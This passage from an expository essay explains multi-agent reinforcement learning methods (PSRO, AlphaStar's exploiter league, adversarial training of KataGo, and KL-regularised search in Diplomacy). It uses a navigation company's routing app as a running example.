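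3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those weights.
4. Add the new policies to the sets and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1 and both players starting from rock, the loop ends after three rounds:

| Policies in the set | Solution of the small game | Best response | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
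| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each with probability 1/3 | None is better | 0 |

The learner is exactly as exploitable after two rounds as at the start, and it becomes safe only when the last missing strategy enters the set. In the worst case the set has to include every strategy in the game, although Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games need far fewer.

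Alternating training is the special case of PSRO that puts all the weight on the opponent's latest policy. Fictitious play weights all past policies equally. PSRO can also set the weights by solving for an equilibrium, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that responses to equilibrium policies may fail in parts of the game that those policies never reach. In the navigation company's case, once the detour no longer benefits the driver who takes it, the equilibrium may give that driver no weight, and the learner may forget how to respond. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a minimum weight. With ten policies and their exploration rate of 0.4, each gets at least 4 per cent.

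The payoff table takes a lot of computation to fill, because ten policies per player make 100 combinations for two players and ten million for seven. Lanctot and colleagues also built an approximate version of their method that avoids the table and trains a fixed number of levels in parallel. They tested it in laser tag, where two players score by hitting each other with light beams. When policies that had learned together in ordinary training were paired with policies from another run of the same training, their combined reward fell by 34 to 72 per cent, depending on the map. With the approximate version, it fell by 5.5 to 15 per cent.

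In a small version of poker, exploitability fell faster with PSRO and the parallel version than with a neural form of fictitious play, but fictitious play ended up less exploitable. The PSRO policies did better against fixed, weaker opponents. None of these experiments started from demonstrations, so they test only the second half of the scheme.

The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites applications of the method to air combat between drones and to red teaming, the search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. To make the method more efficient, *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the game simulations, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the experience needed to train best responses. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has language models write the policies as code to make them easier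 to read.

### A league with dedicated exploiters

AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, is the largest example here that begins with demonstrations. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate the play in 971,000 replays by the top 22 per cent of players, then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

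Three kinds of program trained together in a league, which also kept frozen copies of their earlier versions:

- *Main agents* are the ones meant for use. They played themselves, past members of the league, and opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
- *Main exploiters* trained mostly against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses. Once one beat all of them in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, a copy joined the league and the exploiter restarted from the human clone.
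- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

AlphaStar plays more often against opponents that it is more likely to lose to. It draws an opponent that it beats with probability x in proportion to (1 − x)ᵏ for some positive k. With k = 2, an opponent that it beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats nine times in ten. The league created almost 900 players in 44 days, so drawing opponents uniformly would give a newly found exploit about one game in 900, and training might not correct the weakness. The weighting has much the same purpose as the maximum over deviations in BLADES.

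The clone alone ranked above 84 per cent of human players, and the final program ranked above 99.8 per cent. In a smaller experiment on one map, main agents trained without any exploiters reached a rating of 1,540 points. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. But the opponents in this test included league exploiters from the full training run, which favours programs that had practised against that kind of opponent.

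Rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three agents beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time, were common in the league. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. This suggests that the main agents were improving and not just cycling through the same strategies.

The main agents also did increasingly well against 17 opponents that followed particular human strategies and were held out of training. This is better evidence of robustness, but it isn't a search for the worst opponent. Vinyals and colleagues write that their anonymous matches against humans do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. A haulier who uses the app every day would face the same policy repeatedly, unlike the humans in those matches.

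### Robust only to familiar exploiters?

The best test of this training is to freeze the learner afterwards and train a new exploiter against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues did this for Go in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, after a simple opponent had beaten the superhuman program KataGo by capturing large rings of stones. Go should be a favourable case because it has an exact simulator, a known reward and only two players, and a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack.

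Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, starting some of its practice games from positions typical of the attack and later raising the share of such games to a few tenths of a per cent. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of alternating training, in which the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional neural network, in case the convolutional network caused the weakness.

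| Defence | Attacker's wins before new training | Attacker's wins after new training |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (version of December 2023) | 0% | 65% with 4,096 positions examined per move; 91% with 512, using a different trick |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% for the previous round's attacker, with 256 positions | 81% with 512 positions; 4% with 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% with 512 positions | 78% with 65,536 positions |

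The number of positions is the defender's search budget, and even 512 is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. The 81 per cent came from an attacker that had never played the earlier defenders and used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the final defender. It still found a ring attack, though the ring had a different shape.

The defences made the program harder to exploit. The same attacker's win rate stalled at 4 per cent when the defender searched more deeply, whereas the original attack had quickly generalised to deeper search. However, the attacker from the last of the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, won 42 per cent of games even when the defender examined 65,536 positions. The hardened program was therefore robust mainly to exploiters it had already faced. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation and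 that the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

Results from the last two years are mostly consistent. Trained exploiters still won most of their games in the 2026 fighting game, and still gained something in Liar's Poker after longer self-play. But when language models bargained, with rewards that weren't directly opposed, training the buyer and seller together reduced their total earnings.

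An exploiter can also miss a deviation. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) show a Diplomacy position in which France is strong against all but two of Austria's possible moves. Random sampling finds one of these two about once in a million tries. Making small changes to moves that were already good was more successful, but this works when profitable deviations resemble ordinary play. If the company's simulated drivers find no profitable deviation, they may simply have searched in the wrong places.

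### Drift from the expert's conventions

Training against exploiters can also erase the convention that made the demonstrations worth copying. Suppose the old app always sent Ana through the tunnel and Ben to the ring road. Training on rewards alone could swap their roles, which is also an equilibrium with zero regret. But if Ana still takes the tunnel out of habit and the new app sends Ben there too, both take 40 minutes.

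Bakhtin and colleagues observed something similar on a large scale when they trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy without human data. A program based on human games did extremely badly when it joined six copies of DORA, and DORA underperformed when one copy joined six programs based on human games. Self-play had apparently led DORA to an equilibrium incompatible with how people play.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play still drifts away from equilibria that suit human players when it starts from a human clone. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed another option, adding demonstrations to the training itself. According to *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social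 Conventions* (2020), the extra data let self-play reach the existing convention from a wider range of starting points.

A more direct remedy charges the learner for departing from the clone. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their version piKL. If τ is the cloned human policy for player i, piKL looks for an equilibrium in which each player maximises

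uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · Σ_a πᵢ(a) log( πᵢ(a) / τ(a) ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree. The number λ sets the price of disagreement. If action a is worth Q(a) given what the others do, the best choice is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ).

Suppose people choose an action 10 per cent of the time, and its value is 0.2 higher than that of the only alternative. The learner chooses it 12 per cent of the time at λ = 1, about 45 per cent at λ = 0.1, and practically always at λ = 0.01.

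The penalty can leave the policy exploitable. At an equilibrium of the penalised game, switching to action a can't gain more in true reward than the extra penalty it incurs, which is at most λ · log(1/τ(a)). For an action that people choose 1 per cent of the time, that limit is 0.46 at λ = 0.1. Jacob and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for two-player zero-sum games, where their algorithm is guaranteed to approach such an equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't cover Diplomacy, which has seven players.

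They also prove that the final divergence from the human policy is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the rewards. With D = 1 and λ = 0.1 the bound is 10, which would allow the learner always to choose an action that people choose once in 22,000 times. Any close resemblance to human play at such settings is therefore an experimental finding and does not follow from the bound.

In Diplomacy, piKL chose candidate moves from the clone and searched one turn ahead, with λ setting the penalty for departing from the clone. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves better than search without the penalty and scored about 5 per cent more. In a mixed pool of eight programs, the λ = 0.001 version averaged 32.9 per cent of the total score, compared with 7.9 per cent for the clone.

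Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 paper then combined the penalty with self-play training. Their program assumes that the other players stay close to human habits, but uses a smaller λ for its own moves. In 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous humans, two versions of the program had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. Vinyals and colleagues found a similar result in a one-map StarCraft II experiment. A policy cloned from human play scored 936 points, and reinforcement learning starting from that policy reached 1,020 without a penalty for deviating from it and 1,400 with one.

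So regularisation addresses the objection fairly well when there is plenty of human data. However, Jacob and colleagues measured strength and resemblance to people, and a high score against a pool of programs doesn't show how much a trained exploiter would gain.

The penalty also has a weakness in the states that matter most here, such as the village, where τ is only the clone's guess at the old app's policy. If the clone sends the tractor up the side road 99 per cent of the time, the bridge must be worth about 4.6λ more to the learner than the side road before the formula makes it split evenly between the two. If the clone's guess is wrong, the penalty keeps the learner close to a mistake, just as it would keep it close to a real convention. The company could lower λ only in states with few records, which would keep the learner close to the old app on the main roads and leave it free to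 depart from the clone in the village. The policy it learned there would then depend on the reward the company had assumed for the lorry driver.
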